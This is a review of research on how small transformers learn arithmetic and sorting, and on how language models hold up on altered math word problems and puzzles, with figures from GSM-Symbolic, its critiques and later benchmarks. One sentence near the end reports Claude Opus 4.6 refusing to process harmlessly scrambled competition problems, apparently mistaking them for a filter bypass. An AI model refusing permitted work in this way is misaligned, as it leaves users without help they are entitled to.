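Suppose a network uses only the hundreds digit of one of the four numbers. If that digit is 0, the sum averages about 1,550 and its thousands digit is most likely 1. If it is 9, the sum averages about 2,450 and its thousands digit is most likely 2. A network that can't add yet can therefore lower its loss by using this correlation. The units digit of the sum has no comparable correlation, because whatever the units digit of one number, the other three make every final digit equally likely.

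The researchers prove that an input digit becomes informative about the answer digit in its own column once that column's carry out is known. For example, if the four units digits produce no carry and one of them is 9, the other three must be 0 and the answer ends in 9. The thousands digit of the answer is the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it makes the hundreds digit easier to learn, and on this account each later stage depends on the one before it in the same way.

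During training, the mutual information between the input digits and the network's predictions rose in sharp steps to the level present in the data. These steps coincided with drops in the training loss. The timing fits the account, but the researchers note that it does not show how the network represents carries internally.

An ablation gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Error rates for the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random answers also make training noisier, which could have caused the failure, so the researchers ran a control that kept the correct answers but excluded the thousands digit from the loss. Error rates for the three lower digits still stayed near 90% for 800,000 steps.

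Randomising other digits had weaker effects.

| Randomised digit | Answer written backwards | Answer written in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | No lower digit learned | No lower digit learned |
| Hundreds | Tens error stays above 20%, units not learned | Tens and units learned, about five times later |
| Tens | Units learned | Not reported |
| Units | All higher digits learned | Not reported |

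The highest digit is necessary in both formats, but the other digits depend on each other less than the account implies. Networks learned the units digit even when the tens digit was pure noise.

Learning addition in an unusual order also did not make the networks fragile. The researchers tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, on numbers that shared their first two digits, and on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. Networks that added two numbers got at least 98% of each kind right, and those that added four got 95–97%. All the test numbers were the same length as those in training, so the tests don't cover the failures on longer numbers that Shintani and others found.

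### Numbers that swap their endings

Sorting was less robust. The network received four numbers with three or four digits each and had to write them in ascending order. Shorter numbers come first, numbers of equal length are ordered by their first digit, and each later digit matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

The network learned the lengths first, placing the commas correctly before it got any digits right. It then learned to compare the four digit positions mostly at the same time, though the last position took longer. Early on, it combined these skills wrongly. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it often began its answer with 2 because 2 is the smallest first digit, even though 2774 is the only four-digit number and therefore the largest. This error peaked at 78% after 150 steps and then declined.

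A similar clash occurred in a simpler task, deciding which of two four-digit numbers is larger. At about step 200, the network temporarily got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the first digit. At that point it was learning to answer "equal" when digits match, and three of the four digits in these pairs match. Zhao and colleagues apply the term "shattered compositionality" most strongly to cases like these, in which partly learned skills interfere with one another.

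By the end of training, the sorting network got only 1.7% of ordinary test problems wrong. In many of its mistakes, it combined parts of two numbers from the list into numbers that were not in it. For example, 6589 and 6682 could come out as 6582 and 6689. The researchers call these mixing errors.

They suspected that mixing errors occur more often when two digit comparisons conflict, so they built two sets of test lists. In 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, the middle number with the smaller second digit also has the smaller last digit, so the comparisons agree. In 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, it has the larger last digit, so they conflict. The second digit settles the order in both lists, which makes the last digit irrelevant. Mixing errors occurred in 3.61% of the lists with agreeing comparisons and 6.63% of those with conflicting ones.

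In a further test, the researchers kept the conflict and varied which other digits the two middle numbers shared.

| List | First digits of the middle numbers | Third digits | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999 | Same | Same | 6.63% |
| 1000, 6589, 7682, 9999 | Different | Same | 3.61% |
| 1000, 6589, 6672, 9999 | Same | Different | 0% |
| 1000, 6589, 5672, 9999 | Different | Different | 0% |

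The errors disappeared when the third digits differed, which suggests that copying is part of the problem. After writing 658, the network has to write the digit that follows the 8, but 8 occurs in both numbers, followed by 9 in one and 2 in the other. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' theory predicts trouble with copying repeated symbols for the same reason. If the network is also biased toward the smaller last digit, that bias helps in the agreeing lists and hurts in the conflicting ones. This explanation fits the figures, but the researchers measured only the network's outputs and did not trace how it produces them.

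The choice of training lists mattered more than any of this. In one version, the researchers drew each number at random from 0 to 9999. The network soon reached perfect accuracy on new lists drawn the same way, but it got fewer than 10% right when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. Only about one random list in 57,000 has this mix of lengths, so an ordinary held-out test would almost never include one. When numbers differed only in the last digit, the network compared those digits correctly about 70% of the time. It learned both skills only after the researchers balanced lengths and shared digits in the training data.

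### Larger models and written steps

Zhao and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks of 20 million and 100 million weights. Both learned the digits in the same order as the smaller network but needed more training steps. They also fine-tuned the pre-trained model Pythia-1B, which got none of the sums right beforehand. It too learned the highest digit first, though it was still making mistakes after 200,000 steps. They tested larger networks only on addition, so it is unclear whether a larger network would also mix up numbers when sorting.

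Training networks to write out intermediate steps had a larger effect. In one scratchpad format, the network groups the digits by place value before it answers. For 811 + 856 + 239 + 313, it writes the four hundreds digits in a bracket multiplied by 100, does the same for the tens and the units, and then gives the answer, 2219. A longer format also includes the three column totals, which are 21, 10 and 19 here. Networks needed about 60,000 steps to learn the task without a scratchpad, 10,000 with the short format and 1,000 with the long one. They still learned the thousands digit first with both formats, although with the long one they then learned the other three digits almost together. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that neither format produced the human order. The sixtyfold speed-up is probably more important than the order for accuracy on these sums.

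### Word problems with extra clauses

The researchers looked for similar brittleness in language models using GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems. They picked 50 problems that involve adding several amounts and wrote versions with one to six extra clauses. In one problem, the total number of crayons in six boxes of 8, seven boxes of 5 and one box of 11 is 94. Adding a clause about four boxes of 6 green crayons changes the answer to 118.

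The researchers tested ten open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, three of them specialised for mathematics. All ten lost accuracy as the number of clauses grew. Models often left out a term or counted one twice. In one case, a model correctly listed nine amounts that add up to 592, then added 48 one extra time and answered 640. The researchers see a resemblance to mixing errors, but say the result does not prove that language models use the same mechanisms as the small transformers.

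The extra clauses also make the problems harder for anyone. In one original problem, three cities have 260 sheep between them. The version with six extra clauses has nine owners, each with several times as many sheep as the next, and the answer is 327,720. The decline could therefore come from occasional mistakes in applying a sound method, as when language models add very long numbers. All ten models are small and date from 2024, so the result does not describe current frontier models.

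### GSM-Symbolic

In the earlier benchmark *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered the same kind of problem without always making it longer. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each model saw eight solved examples before each question and wrote out its reasoning.

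Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, though for some, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the drop was negligible. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data.

They also varied the number of clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which is $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer is $24. Adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 makes it $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, by a larger amount each time. The longer questions are harder, like the extended problems of Zhao and colleagues, so the fall does not show that the models only imitate familiar problems.

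The most widely quoted result comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of word problems with added clauses that don't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on these problems fell by up to 65%, and putting eight worked versions of the same question in the prompt did not fix this for most models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and cannot reason formally.

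### Objections to the drops

Chance would produce some of the variation in GSM-Symbolic scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that a model's score varied between the 50 test sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But each set has only 100 questions. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of its 50 scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap is somewhat smaller if some questions are easier than others. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) uses the GSM-Symbolic paper as a case study to argue that many evaluations of language models lack basic statistical analysis.

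*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyses the results for 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only half of the models showed a statistically significant change between the original questions and the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close to the original. After accounting for the larger numbers, only about five of the 20 models still showed a significant drop. The reanalysis did not include closed models such as GPT-4o.

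The kiwi questions raise a different objection, because some of the added clauses may be relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release this dataset, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recreates it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one numerical clause, meant to be irrelevant, for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then checked whether a reasonable solver might use each clause, and kept only the 117 (12.4%) that it judged irrelevant. It accepted "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", but rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.

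On the unchecked questions, accuracy dropped by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 checked ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe frontier models. But the version of GPT-4o it tested is from August 2024, which suggests that the drop disappeared because of the questions and not because of progress since then.

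However, GPT-5.5 removed questions whose added clauses it classified as possibly relevant, and those clauses are probably the ones that mislead language models. Most people would count Oliver's small kiwis, so a filter that rejects such questions could hide real mistakes. When Claude Opus did the checking, it kept 36% of the questions, and the two models agreed only modestly on which to keep. With 117 questions, a drop of a few points could also go undetected. The post shows that much of the original effect depends on ambiguous wording, but it doesn't show how much of the effect a careful human reader would share. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examines which parts of a model are responsible when an irrelevant clause leads to a wrong answer.

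### Puzzles made larger

A related dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. The paper uses four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the size grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping two groups of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

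The researchers compared "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with similar models that do not. When both used the same amount of computation, the ordinary models did better on small puzzles and the thinking models did better on medium ones. Both failed on large ones.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that a problem in the test can need a long answer without being hard. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. At ten tokens per move, a full list would need more than 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

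Even without an output limit, small error rates add up over so many moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives formulas for the length of the shortest solutions and models how errors compound. The table applies those formulas to a solver that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Size N | Moves, Tower of Hanoi | Chance of a perfect solution | Moves, checkers | Chance of a perfect solution |
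|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 35 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 120 | 89% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0% | 255 | 77% |

A nearly reliable solver would therefore collapse suddenly on the Tower of Hanoi, so the collapse does not mean that the solver lacks the rule. The critics call their own experiment preliminary. A recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model can write it from memory, so the program does not show that the model could carry out the procedure itself.

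Some of the river puzzles also had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, for example, five pairs can cross but six cannot. The unsolvable puzzles could still have usefully tested whether a model notices that a problem has no solution, but only if the scoring had given credit for noticing.

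### Where stronger models still fail

Golsefid (2026) did give credit for that in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. She generated 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 questions that GSM-Symbolic started from, and automatically checked whether each alteration preserved the answer. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The middle rows give accuracy with more weight on more heavily altered questions.

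| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Reworded | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Contradictory instructions added | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Impossible premise noticed | 7–8 | 7–8 | 7–8 | 47 |

Rewording and irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o-mini lost more than 20 points when the question contained irrelevant sentences. All four models did worse when the prompt included instructions such as one to ignore the operation the question called for. They did worst on problems with impossible premises. When someone gave away 15 of their 12 apples, for example, the three commercial models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number.

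The prompt specified a final number in a fixed format, which may have encouraged this. But with the same prompt, the models still declined to answer 92–95% of the questions that lacked necessary information. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the refusals, and nobody checked its grades against human grades. The smallest model detected impossible premises most often, so this skill doesn't seem to follow from general ability.

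Stronger models have since replaced these four. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) covers twelve newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Its title suggests that calculating well and rejecting a bad problem are still separate skills, though its problems concern mechanical limits, not school arithmetic.

On harder problems, the size of the drop depends strongly on the model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition, and changes only how the text is written. Its 13 transformations include reversing the letters of every word, alternating the words of two problems, and writing the text into a grid in a zigzag. In nearly every case the prompt explains how to undo the change, so a person with pen and paper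 could recover the original problem.

Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and by 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%, and some scored zero on individual transformations. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen about 1%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the altered text. The researchers guess that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them.

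These figures are better evidence about reading than about mathematical rules, since a model has to decode the text before it can start on the problem. The tests also limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, so some of the open models' losses may reflect the length of the decoding, as with the long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar gap between models when the error is in the reasoning rather than the problem. The study planted a mathematical mistake in a partly written solution and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B, but by more than 50% for Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B. Small models often carried the wrong value to the end.

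Golikov and colleagues also ran a test without scrambled text. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last one, which was worded as usual. All the open-weight models they tested, with between 7 and 120 billion weights, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. The commercial models were less affected, but the researchers tested them only on single problems and sequences of four.
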